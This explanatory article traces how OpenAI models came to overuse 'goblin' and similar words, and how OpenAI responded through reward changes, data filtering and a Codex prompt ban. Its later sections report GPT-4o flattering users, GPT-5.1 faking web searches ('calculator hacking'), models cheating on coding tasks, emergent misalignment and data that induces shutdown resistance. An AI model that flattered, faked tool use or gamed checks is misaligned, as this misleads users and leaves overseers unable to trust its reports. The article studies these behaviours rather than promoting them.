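### The order of the training stages

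In step 4, fine-tuning comes after RL, the reverse of the usual order. This suggests that OpenAI alternates between the two, but that is an outsider's inference.

Other developers' recipes make the inference plausible. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* summarises several. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with fine-tuning, then RL, then more fine-tuning on selected outputs, then a final round of RL. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 combined three specialist models by fine-tuning on their outputs, and also finished with RL. For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds in which the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model selected the best, and Meta trained on those. That recipe had no RL of the kind described here, but a reward model that scored answers mentioning goblins higher could still have made them more common each round.

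Alternation within one model isn't essential to OpenAI's loop, because rollouts from GPT-5.4 could also have served as examples for GPT-5.5.

A newer training method could pass on a verbal tic without reusing any text. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which several developers adopted in 2026, the new model writes its own answers, and training pulls its word probabilities towards those of specialist "teacher" models. If a teacher favoured the word "goblin", the new model could learn to favour it too, and developers would have no file of the teacher's answers to search for the word. OpenAI has not said whether it uses this method.

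### What OpenAI found in GPT-5.5

OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data and found "many datapoints" containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The company did not give a count or share, or say who or what wrote them. If the data held ten million examples, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 10,000 matches, some of them from fantasy stories. Comparing the data with an older model's would show whether the words had become more common.

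OpenAI's later *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), a filing under the European Union's AI Act, confirms that the company trained GPT-5.5 partly on text generated by its own models, "including GPT-5.4". It adds that specialised models may write examples for instruction following and coding, but doesn't specify at which stage of training OpenAI used any of this material. The filing also states that GPT-5.5 is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, so anything it took from GPT-5.4 probably came through data rather than inherited weights.

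Goblins could have entered that data in other ways. According to the filing, OpenAI may train on ChatGPT and Codex conversations, depending on users' privacy settings, and these contain answers from older models. It also used web pages that its crawler collected until about December 2025. Some of those pages may quote ChatGPT, but the crawl ended before the complaints of March 2026 and the jokes of April, so GPT-5.5 is very unlikely to have learned the word from them.

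The other evidence is OpenAI's chart of weekly average mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" in its products. Mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped after the company retired Nerdy in mid-March. GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy option, then showed "another increase over GPT‑5.4 (even without 'Nerdy')".

The size of the increase depends on whether OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 before or after Nerdy was retired, and the caption could mean either. Nerdy had accounted for two thirds of all goblin mentions, so retiring it should have cut the overall rate to about a third of its previous level. If GPT-5.5 exceeded the rate from before the retirement, goblins had become about three times as common in answers without the Nerdy prompt. If it exceeded only the lower rate afterwards, the rise may have been small.

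GPT-5.5 users couldn't select the Nerdy prompt, so it can't explain the rise in goblin mentions. A model that had learned from GPT-5.4's answers would be expected to mention goblins without that prompt, so the rise is consistent with GPT-5.5 picking up the habit from its training data.

But it fits other explanations as well. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, and the company has not said whether it used the Nerdy reward to train the model. If it did, the reward could have encouraged goblins in GPT-5.5 directly, even though the model's users never had the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 also had new pretraining, and OpenAI may have changed other rewards or the default tone. To isolate the effect of the reused answers, OpenAI would have to fine-tune two copies of one model, with and without the creature examples, and give both the same RL. It has reported no such test. OpenAI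 says only that later training "can spread or reinforce" a tic, especially when developers reuse the outputs as fine-tuning or preference data, and does not estimate how much this contributed.

### Copying a habit and making it stronger

Researchers have good evidence that models pick up the style of other models' writing. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) studied distillation, in which a "student" model trains on a "teacher" model's answers. It found that students keep some of their teacher's characteristic sequences of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a particular run of nouns and verbs. These patterns identified the teacher better than simple word counts did. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) picked out the ten most characteristic sequences of each candidate teacher and found that students tended to reproduce their own teacher's.

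*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a habit grows as it passes from model to model. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a superstitious belief in good luck. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the altered model's answers, used that copy's answers to train another, and so on. A judge model scored the strength of the trait out of 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later as amplification.

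The traits mostly held steady or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat answers, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. Amplification was also hard to repeat. In one run, a model grew more superstitious until it answered almost entirely in lucky emojis. The researchers reran that case ten times with new random seeds, and none of the reruns reproduced the increase.

With preference training, however, traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights. The researchers trained the model to prefer its own latest answers to those of the original model. When they restarted from the original weights in each cycle, the growth almost always disappeared.

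These small experiments used far less data than a commercial model receives, but they suggest that imitation alone usually preserves or weakens a trait. GPT-5.5 was not a fine-tuned version of GPT-5.4, so it resembled the restarted models more than the continuing ones. If it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, something besides imitation probably contributed. The Nerdy reward may have influenced training again, or OpenAI may have selected high-scoring answers that mentioned goblins unusually often.

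A third possibility is that the reused answers came disproportionately from Nerdy training. Suppose Nerdy rollouts mention goblins 80 times per 1,000 answers and other rollouts once. If 5% of the examples are Nerdy rollouts, the whole set contains about 5 mentions per 1,000. If the developer also removes the Nerdy prompt from those examples, the new model learns that rate as its default, five times the old one, without any further reward. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* tested an extreme version of this. A model wrote answers under an instruction to mention goblins. When the researchers replaced that instruction with "You are a helpful assistant" and trained on the answers, the habit spread widely.

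In theory, repeated copying can also strengthen a habit. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) treats repeated self-training as iterated learning, in which each generation learns a language from the previous one's output and fills the gaps with its own tendencies. It cites a 2024 proof that this process steadily amplifies the tendencies a model starts with, provided the model learns from examples in a roughly Bayesian way. The proof need not contradict Roe and colleagues, because they planted traits that the original model largely lacked, and each fresh copy's own tendencies would tend to pull it back towards ordinary behaviour. OpenAI first clearly saw the goblin habit in GPT-5.1, and if later models leaned that way from the start, repeated copying could have strengthened it.

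### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when they show no visible trace of it, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt telling it to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that isn't purely properly formatted numbers, then fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining examples without the cat prompt. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the teacher's favourite.

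Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Nief and colleagues' tests on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, a love of wolves passed from teacher to student particularly well. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers, while the best student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned them in 50.4%. When the researchers tested the same student without that prompt, the rate fell to 12.9%. The effect vanished when they trained all the model's weights instead of a small added set (LoRA), so it may matter little in large-scale training.

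Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extended the experiment to ten generations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to favour owls, had it continue number sequences, and fine-tuned a fresh copy on the outputs that contained only digits and punctuation. That copy then wrote the numbers used to train the next, and so on. Asked to choose an animal, the original teacher always mentioned owls. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the untrained model mentioned no owls in 300 answers. The researchers ran three chains and chose two of the starting teachers because much of their output passed the filter, so the preference might fade faster in other chains.

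As in the experiments by Roe and colleagues, copying weakened the trait, and there was no reward to strengthen it again. Vo and colleagues also found that a trait can persist without appearing in a model's answers. Without the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted from the untrained model's toward that of the teachers with the owl trait.

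Unlike these owls, the goblins were mentioned in the training examples. A student that imitates "a little goblin in the cache" learns to write about goblins by ordinary fine-tuning, with no hidden signal. It can imitate a visible phrase whoever wrote it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that subliminal learning, by contrast, is most consistent when student and teacher derive from the same model. Subliminal learning might have contributed in GPT-5.5's case, but what OpenAI describes can be explained without it.

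Because the habit involved a visible word, OpenAI could also search the data for it. Other side effects of training data can be hard to foresee, even for experts. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 datasets that read like ordinary training material but produce unexpected behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers tested on 64 datasets predicted the induced behaviour correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model. Ye and colleagues also cite a case from commercial training, in which a set of business-skills examples made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic discovered this only after release.

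## The fixes: retiring Nerdy, changing the training and instructing Codex

To curb the goblin mentions, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the Nerdy reward from its training, filtered training data that contained creature words, and gave GPT-5.5 the Codex instruction. Retiring Nerdy and instructing Codex changed only the text that finished models receive, so these measures could work immediately but did not change the models' weights. Removing the reward and filtering the data affect the weights, but only in models that OpenAI trains afterwards.

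### Retiring Nerdy

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and ChatGPT stopped adding the Nerdy prompt to the start of conversations. OpenAI lists the retirement under the heading "The end of the goblins" but does not say whether the goblins were the only reason. The retirement did not change GPT-5.4's weights, so a user who copied the published parts of the prompt into ChatGPT's custom instructions would probably still have got much the same style, including the goblins.

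OpenAI's traffic figures allow a prediction of the effect. Of every 100 goblin mentions, 66.7 came from the 2.5% of answers that used Nerdy, and 33.3 came from the other 97.5%. Suppose that Nerdy's users kept asking as many questions, and that their new answers mentioned goblins as often as everyone else's:

mentions after retirement = 33.3 × (100 / 97.5) ≈ 34.2

Mentions would fall by about 66%, or by less if these users moved to other playful styles. For example, if their new answers mentioned goblins ten times as often as other answers, mentions would fall by about 58%.

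OpenAI's chart shows a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which the company attributes to Nerdy's retirement, but the post doesn't give the size of the drop. The chart also measures something slightly different from the prediction. It combines "goblin" with "gremlin" and shows models separately, whereas the 66.7% covers "goblin" in all of ChatGPT. If gremlins made up half of the combined mentions and only 40% of gremlin mentions came from Nerdy, the expected fall would be about 53%. Because the chart shows one-week averages, even a sudden drop would appear as a seven-day decline.

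A fall of between a half and two thirds would therefore fit OpenAI's other figures well. A much smaller fall would suggest that Nerdy's former users kept seeing goblins under other settings. Either way, the drop doesn't mean the habit had weakened. In the prediction, the other 97.5% of answers mention goblins as often as before, so someone who had never chosen Nerdy would notice no difference.

OpenAI kept the other personalities. Tom's Guide's *I changed ChatGPT's personality and it's 10x more useful now*, written while Nerdy was available, lists eight options. In September 2026, OpenAI's help page listed the other seven: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains that users can adjust warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji separately.

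Of the remaining personalities, Quirky is the most likely to mention goblins. According to the help page, it uses "creative metaphors, stories, or thought experiments" to explain things, and goblin mentions under Quirky had grown about eightfold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI has not published a figure for Quirky since it retired Nerdy.

### Removing the Nerdy reward

An answer's total score in RL is a weighted sum of reward signals, and OpenAI deleted one of them. If no other signal favours creature words, the bonus D in the drift formula becomes zero. Under the formula, further training then neither raises nor lowers the odds of a creature appearing, because exp(0) is 1.

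OpenAI would need a penalty, meaning a negative D, to reduce the habit through RL. With a D of −0.2 and a β of 0.1, the odds would fall to exp(−2), or about 14%, of their starting value. The company doesn't mention such a penalty. It would also be risky, because a model that lost points for "goblin" might switch to "imp" or "gnome", or put too few monsters in a fantasy story.

Other reward signals could also affect the habit. One that favors clarity might slowly weaken it, while one that favors whimsy even slightly would keep it growing. A D of 0.02, a tenth of the size of that penalty, multiplies the odds by only 1.22 in one round of training but by about 2.2 over four rounds. OpenAI removed what it calls "the goblin-affine reward signal", in the singular. Without the audit's results for the other signals, outsiders can't judge whether any of them rewarded the same habit more weakly.

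Deleting the reward was easy because OpenAI had already retired Nerdy, the personality it was meant to train. If the company had wanted to keep Nerdy, it would have had to repair the reward instead. It could have scored each answer a second time with the creature metaphor replaced by plain words, and used the lower of the two scores. The same repair would also help with any similar rewards behind Quirky or Friendly. Penalizing changes to the model's default persona kept goblins from spreading in small models, but OpenAI doesn't report trying it.

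### Filtering the training data

Filtering acts on the examples that one model passes to the next. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that it had filtered "training data containing creature-words", but in its post on X it referred to data that mentioned creatures in irrelevant contexts. These descriptions could mean quite different filters.

A word filter is easy to apply but crude. The letters "ogre" occur in "progress", so it must at least match whole words. Even then it would delete a folk tale about trolls, advice on getting a raccoon out of an attic and a good answer about how pigeons navigate. The model would still have learned what a pigeon is from pretraining, but its fine-tuning data would contain no examples of how to answer a question about one.

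Filtering by context requires a person or a model to read each match and decide whether the creature belongs there. Suppose that 10,000 examples contain a creature word, and that 4,000 of these are tics and 6,000 are legitimate. A judge that catches 95% of the tics and wrongly rejects 2% of the legitimate uses would delete 3,800 tics and 120 good examples. The word filter would delete all 10,000, including the 6,000 good examples.

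OpenAI evidently paid some attention to context, since it decided that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. It may have dropped "frog" from the list and searched for the other words without reading each match, or it may have judged every example separately.

In the example, the context filter leaves 200 tics, a twentieth of the original number, but a reward could undo that reduction. Goblin mentions under Nerdy grew about fortyfold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and growth on that scale would more than offset a twentyfold cut. The reduction is therefore likely to last only if the reward is removed too.

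A filter also catches only the words on its list, so it would miss a seventh creature that nobody thought of, or a stock joke with no creature in it.

It is also unclear how much of the training data OpenAI filtered. OpenAI describes searching the supervised fine-tuning data and warns that preference data can spread a tic as well. It probably left the pretraining data alone, because deleting every web page that mentions a pigeon would remove useful knowledge for little benefit. So future models will still learn the word "goblin" and its playful uses, and another reward for playfulness could make it common again. OpenAI says only that the two training changes make goblins "less likely to over-appear or show up in inappropriate contexts".

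### Why GPT-5.5 missed the changes

GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, more than five weeks after OpenAI retired Nerdy, but its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Its fine-tuning data already contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins.

At least one OpenAI engineer seems to have thought the problem was already fixed. Eric Provencher, the founder of the programming tool Repo Prompt, posted that GPT-5.5 had written that it would keep watching a task "rather than leave a little perf gremlin running unattended". The engineer replied, "I thought we fixed this sorry", according to Techflie.

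OpenAI could have restarted the training, but that would have been extremely expensive and delayed the release. It could also have briefly fine-tuned the nearly finished model on answers without the creatures. That would have been far cheaper, but any change to the weights can disturb other behaviour, so the company would have had to repeat many of its tests. A line in a prompt takes minutes to write and is easy to delete. OpenAI hasn't explained why it chose the prompt, but it was the obvious choice for a harmless verbal tic in a model close to release.

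OpenAI's employees noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins in Codex, which the company jokingly calls "after all, quite nerdy". That nerdiness may partly explain the goblins. If Codex's ordinary instructions put the model in a state similar to the one the Nerdy prompt produced, they would make it mention goblins more often than the default ChatGPT prompt does.

9to5Mac's *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT developed a goblin fixation* (2026) credits the instruction with solving the problem "before it really materialized for customers". Complaints in early March and after GPT-5.5's release contradict this. The instruction also couldn't have protected everyone, because OpenAI describes it only for Codex. People who used GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT or through other companies' software got the same weights without it.

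### How the Codex instruction works

In Codex, GPT-5.5's prompt includes the ban. Training has made the model likely to follow instructions, so the ban makes it less likely to write "goblin". The habit remains in the model's weights, which the prompt does not change.

In the simple model of transfer, the instruction reduces the part of the log odds that is specific to the prompt. If it subtracts 3, the odds fall to exp(−3) times their previous value, or about a twentieth, and a model that mentioned goblins in 1 answer in 50 would do so in about 1 in 1,000. Deleting the line would return the rate to 1 in 50.

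Unlike filtering, a ban puts the unwanted words in the model's input, and language models tend to reuse words from their input. A capable model should usually follow the ban anyway. The ban is most likely to fail late in a long session, when the instruction is far back in the input, or when the user's own joking prompts the model to join in.

OpenAI has not explained the wording, but its parts make sense. If the line banned only goblins, the model could make the same joke with a gremlin. Listing all six known tic words prevents that, and "other animals or creatures" covers substitutes that nobody has seen yet. The exception for relevant creatures is necessary because programmers write games with goblins in them and plenty of software is named after animals, such as the database CockroachDB.

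The exception is narrow, since a creature must be "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. A model that applied the rule strictly might avoid useful programming terms such as "canary release" (giving a new version to a few users first) and "rubber duck debugging" (finding a fault by explaining the code aloud) unless the user had brought them up. There are no reports of this.

In *The Goblin Incident*, an article for Codex users, Vaughan (2026) complains of an "instruction tax" because Codex has to process the goblin instruction in every session, whether the user is building a fantasy game or banking software. Similar patches may also accumulate. So far the instruction takes up only about 1.4% of the prompt, since its 25 words appear twice and Vaughan puts the prompt at more than 3,500 words.

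### How well such instructions work

There seems to be no published test of how much the line reduces GPT-5.5's goblin mentions. The closest is *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, which reports an hour of experiments on five GPT models. On the three questions that gave the models a chance to mention a goblin, they did so in 18 of 150 answers without a system prompt and 4 of 150 with the Codex prompt.

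The ban appears to have worked, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the thousands of other words in the Codex prompt, which also changed the answers. GPT-5.5's usual favourite word changed from "garden" to "gumption", although the ban didn't cover "garden". The results were also mixed, since GPT-5.4, when asked for a creature beginning with G, named a goblin only when it had the Codex prompt. The ban's exception allowed that answer because the question asked for a creature.

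GPT-5.5 is the only one of the five models that OpenAI wrote the line for, and in the tests it mentioned no goblins with or without the line. This may be partly because the writer set all the models to a high level of reasoning. Techflie reports that LM Arena found GPT-5.5's increase in creature words especially noticeable outside its high-thinking mode.

User reports are no better a test of whether the instruction worked. Vaughan describes Barron Roth's goblins as coming from Codex CLI, which would mean the instruction had failed. But according to Gizmodo, Roth was running GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, which may never have given it to the model.

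Experiments on small models suggest that an instruction can weaken a trained habit without reliably removing it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, for example, trained models sometimes accepted harmful requests or cheated on programming tasks even when a system prompt forbade it.

The line probably works better than those results suggest, because GPT-5.5 follows instructions far better than such small models and its goblin habit was much weaker than these trained behaviours. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model will drop a trained habit just because its instructions forbid it.

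Vaughan suggests two more defences that users can set up themselves. One is a rule in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that Codex reads for a particular project. Vaughan's version calls for precise technical terms and forbids metaphors in code comments. It covers tics that nobody has identified yet, and it doesn't put the word "goblin" in the prompt. Like OpenAI's instruction, though, it works only if the model follows it.

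The other is a short script that runs after Codex edits a file, searches the text for the six creature words and asks the user to confirm the edit if it finds one. The script works whether or not the model follows instructions. However, Vaughan's version only looks for each word standing alone in the singular, so it would miss "goblins" and a variable called "goblin_cache". The missed variable names matter because Vaughan lists fantasy-themed ones among the symptoms.

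### Letting the goblins back in

OpenAI published a command for people who want to use Codex without the ban. It works in four steps:

1. It creates an empty temporary file.
2. It finds GPT-5.5's instructions in the copy that Codex keeps on the user's computer.
3. It copies them into the temporary file, leaving out every line that contains the word "goblins".
4. It starts Codex with GPT-5.5 and tells it to use the temporary file as its instructions.

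The third step removes both copies of the ban, along with anything else on the same lines. The command reads Codex's stored copy without changing it, although Vaughan writes that it strips the instructions from that copy. The ban therefore returns the next time the user starts Codex in the normal way.

The command only removes a restraint, so any goblins that appear come from GPT-5.5's weights and the rest of the prompt. A researcher could also use it to run the missing experiment by giving Codex the same tasks with and without the line, keeping everything else the same, and counting the creatures mentioned.

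The experiment would need far more than ten answers per version. Suppose GPT-5.5 mentions goblins in 1% of answers without the line and 0.25% with it. A researcher would need about 1,700 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Collecting that many answers would be easy to automate.

OpenAI could also use the instruction to change a later model's weights. GPT-5.5 would write answers with the instruction in place, and OpenAI would remove the instruction from those examples before fine-tuning the next model on them. The new model would then learn to leave out irrelevant mentions of goblins by default. If the instruction stayed in the examples, the model might learn to leave them out only when told to. Nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that it has trained a model this way.

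### The models since GPT-5.5

OpenAI has released several models since it published its explanation. The Sol and Luna versions of GPT-5.6 arrived in July 2026. On 6 August, updated GPT-5.6 models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, while Codex kept the July versions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September, according to Wright's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026). Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that by late November, OpenAI was rolling out GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT and had set a retirement date for GPT-5.6.

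These are the first models that could have benefited from the changes to training. How much they benefited depends partly on how OpenAI built them. A model trained from scratch on filtered data, without the Nerdy reward, should mention far fewer goblins. But if OpenAI made GPT-5.6 by training GPT-5.5 further, GPT-5.6 would have started with GPT-5.5's tendency to mention goblins, and removing the reward would only have kept it from growing.

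There appear to be no published counts of creature words in GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2. OpenAI's chart stops at GPT-5.5, and LM Arena's plot dates from April. The goblins are no longer in the news, but that is weak evidence that the fixes worked, because people may have tired of the joke.

It is also unclear whether Codex's instructions for newer models still include the ban. Anyone who has Codex installed can check by putting a newer model's name in the second step of OpenAI's command. The result would not by itself show whether the habit remains, because OpenAI might have kept the line as a precaution after the habit had gone, or deleted it because the remaining mentions of goblins were too few to justify the space.

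Written instructions are still a common way to adjust a finished model. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance*, which covers GPT-6.2, suggests text that developers can add to their prompts, such as a reminder for the model to check that its work is complete before ending a turn.

LM Arena is well placed to supply the missing figures, because it can compare many models' answers and did not tell them to avoid creatures. A new count should include answers written with little reasoning, where GPT-5.5's habit was most noticeable. It should also cover more than OpenAI's six words, because if the filter removed goblins while some other reward still favoured whimsy, the newer models might mention a different creature instead.

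## What the case shows about AI alignment, and where readers disagree

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. The goblin mentions were a small alignment failure, because OpenAI didn't intend its models to call things like contract clauses goblins. People who accept OpenAI's account disagree about how much people can learn from such a small failure.

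OpenAI presents the goblins as a quirk that some people find delightful and others annoying. It also calls them a "powerful example" of how rewards shape behaviour in unexpected ways, and says the investigation produced new tools for auditing its models. The best argument for this reading is that the Nerdy reward stood out as soon as the audit began. But the audit depended on a researcher's hunch about two words, and it came too late for GPT-5.5. The tools seem good at diagnosing a habit that someone has already noticed, which is a different task from detecting an unknown one.

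Some researchers saw the episode as ordinary transfer in reinforcement learning, or as the expected result of training models on earlier models' answers. Both descriptions fit OpenAI's account.

An ordinary process can still be worrying. If rewarded habits usually spread beyond the setting where they were rewarded, other habits are probably spreading too. Developers can know this happens and still not know which habit to look for, and Ye and colleagues found that even machine-learning researchers predict side effects little better than chance.

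### Goblins and paperclips

*The goblins are the paperclips*, a LessWrong essay from May 2026, treats the episode as a warning. Its title refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine told to maximise paperclips uses every available resource to make them. The essay draws only on the modest part of that story, in which a system finds a shortcut to a narrow goal, training reinforces the shortcut, and the behaviour continues where the goal was never meant to apply. OpenAI's goal was a nerdy style, and the shortcut was to use creature metaphors.

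One objection to the paperclip story, which the essay takes from a column by Joshua Gans, is that a machine would have to improve itself to gain that much power. That would mean creating something capable of overriding it, so the machine would have a reason to hold back. The essay replies that reward signals and shared weights were enough to spread the goblin references, without any agent or strategic decision.

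That is a fair description of the goblins, and the writer does not claim to have refuted Gans. But the description leaves out the agent, and with it most of what made Bostrom's machine dangerous. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a model pursued goblins as a goal, hid them or resisted correction. Mentions of goblins were also unusually easy to count. The comparison works better for how the habit arose and spread. The reward favoured something its designers had not intended, the effect reached people who had never chosen Nerdy, and OpenAI understood what was happening only after several releases.

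The essay also argues that leaks of this kind are probably much more common than people notice. This is plausible, but one case that became famous because people noticed it can't show how many others they missed. The essay describes the remedy as "asking the model nicely not to do it", but OpenAI also deleted the reward and filtered the data.

A LessWrong commenter called the fix "fairly superficial" and said OpenAI's RL process was poorly understood. The commenter added that a superintelligent AI would not let its developers undo this kind of mistake. Another user replied that OpenAI might still learn the lesson later.

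It is reasonable to call the Codex instruction superficial, but less so the changes to training. Still, deleting one reward doesn't explain why that reward favoured creatures, or show whether other rewards have similar biases. The remark about superintelligence concerns a system that resists its developers, and the goblin case provides no evidence either way about such resistance.

### Flattery and fake searches

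A year before the goblin post, another ChatGPT reward had gone wrong with more serious effects. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. By 27 April it could see the problem, and it changed the system prompt that night. The next day it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

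The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Adding a new term to a weighted sum can weaken an existing term even if that term keeps its weight, because it then determines the result of fewer comparisons between answers.

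OpenAI's evaluations of the update generally looked good, none of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The user trial could miss much the same problems as the new reward, since it also measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later described this as the wrong call. In both cases, a few people noticed something that the standard tests missed.

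OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update within days because the fault appeared all at once and a better version was available. The goblin habit had grown over several releases, so returning to a model without it would probably have meant giving up months of other improvements.

After the flattery episode, OpenAI promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them well. It still released GPT-5.5 knowing about the goblins. That was defensible because the metaphor was harmless, but for the same reason the case is a poor test of whether OpenAI will keep its promise.

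GPT-5.1 had a worse habit than mentioning goblins. It sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". In a passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader, OpenAI says that a training bug caused the habit by accidentally rewarding superficial use of the web tool, and that the habit made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour once the model was in use.

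*The goblins are the paperclips* ends by predicting that the next instance "probably won't be a noun". An accidental reward had already produced such a habit, calculator hacking, in the same model where OpenAI first clearly saw the goblins. Calculator hacking shows that accidental rewards in commercial training can produce deception as well as whimsy. But there is no evidence that it spread from one prompt to another as the goblins did, so it supports only part of the essay's argument.

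### When narrow training causes wider harm

In each of these cases, the model did more of something that a reward had favoured. A more worrying possibility is that training a model in one bad habit also teaches it others. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises the best-known evidence, from experiments by Betley and colleagues in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code that the user had not asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code presented as teaching material. These results suggest that both the code and the apparent intention behind it mattered.

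*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved more widely afterward. This is closer to OpenAI's situation because the training was RL and the cheating earned a reward.

The goblins did not spread in this way, and there are no reports that the Nerdy training made the models dishonest or hostile. That would make sense if the wider effect depends on what a behaviour implies about the character who does it, since a goblin metaphor implies little worse than whimsy. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the wide spread as still contested. It also cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the measurement can confuse misalignment with a general loss of ability.

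*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tests whether a firmly trained character protects a model from a bad reward, as developers might hope. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour the United States and prefer certain cheeses. The last two were easy to measure because the original model had no such preferences.

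The researchers then used RL to reward rule-breaking in two experiments. In the first, models earned rewards for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests were rewritten as maths problems. The original model, which had no character training, went from giving harmful answers to 8% of such requests to 82% in 60 steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then and caught up with the original by step 120. When the researchers kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate at step 120 was 65%. In the second experiment, which used coding environments that allowed cheating, character-trained models also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward adherence to the constitution did not reduce the cheating.

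The character-trained models seemed to have retained their rules. Before 92% of their harmful answers, their written reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because an improvised blade was "just a small weapon". The figure was 34% for the model without character training.

Like the Nerdy reward, the reward for harmful answers applied under one condition, but its effect mostly stayed within that condition. In the model without character training, harmful answers became somewhat more common for requests rewritten as code and barely more common for plain requests. This is probably partly because Khursheed and colleagues penalised harmful answers to plain requests during the same training. The Nerdy reward included no such penalty.

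The study's findings on wider harm are also more hopeful than those of MacDiarmid and colleagues. Severe misalignment outside the trained behaviour stayed near zero after both kinds of RL, although all the models took harmful actions more often in one test after the maths training. The study also found that RL can weaken an unrelated trait as well as strengthen one. Further RL often eroded the preference for the United States, even when no reward opposed it, while the cheese preference mostly survived.

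These results come from one fairly small model and deliberately artificial rewards, but they suggest that a written rule against irrelevant whimsy would not have stopped the Nerdy reward from encouraging mentions of goblins. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update made the model more sycophantic.

### Looking for a habit with no telltale word

OpenAI's audit sorted answers by whether they contained "goblin" or "gremlin". The same method could work for a trait without a telltale word, such as a condescending tone, if a language model sorted the answers, but it would be less accurate. Suppose that condescension raises an answer's score by 0.08 and appears in 10% of answers, and that the model flags 80% of the condescending answers and 5% of the rest. Only 64% of the flagged answers are then condescending, and the measured difference in score between flagged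 and unflagged answers shrinks to about 0.05. If condescension appears in 1% of answers, the share falls to 14% and the difference to about 0.01, which would be easy to miss.

Someone would also have to think of testing for condescension first. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SURF, a search tool with the same limitation, since a researcher must first describe a type of failure, such as contradicting users who are right. SURF then writes prompts from random combinations of features, scores the model's answers, and reuses the features that led to the worst ones. In one example from the paper, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5+8=13, and it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. When SURF searched GPT-5.1 for wrongful contradictions, 23% of the final examples qualified. Because SURF looks for failures, that figure doesn't show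 how often they happen in ordinary use.

Murray and colleagues also built a tool that traces such failures to patterns in the training data. They demonstrated it on Tülu 3, whose training data is public. Outsiders can't trace the goblins this way because OpenAI hasn't published the training data for its GPT-5 models.

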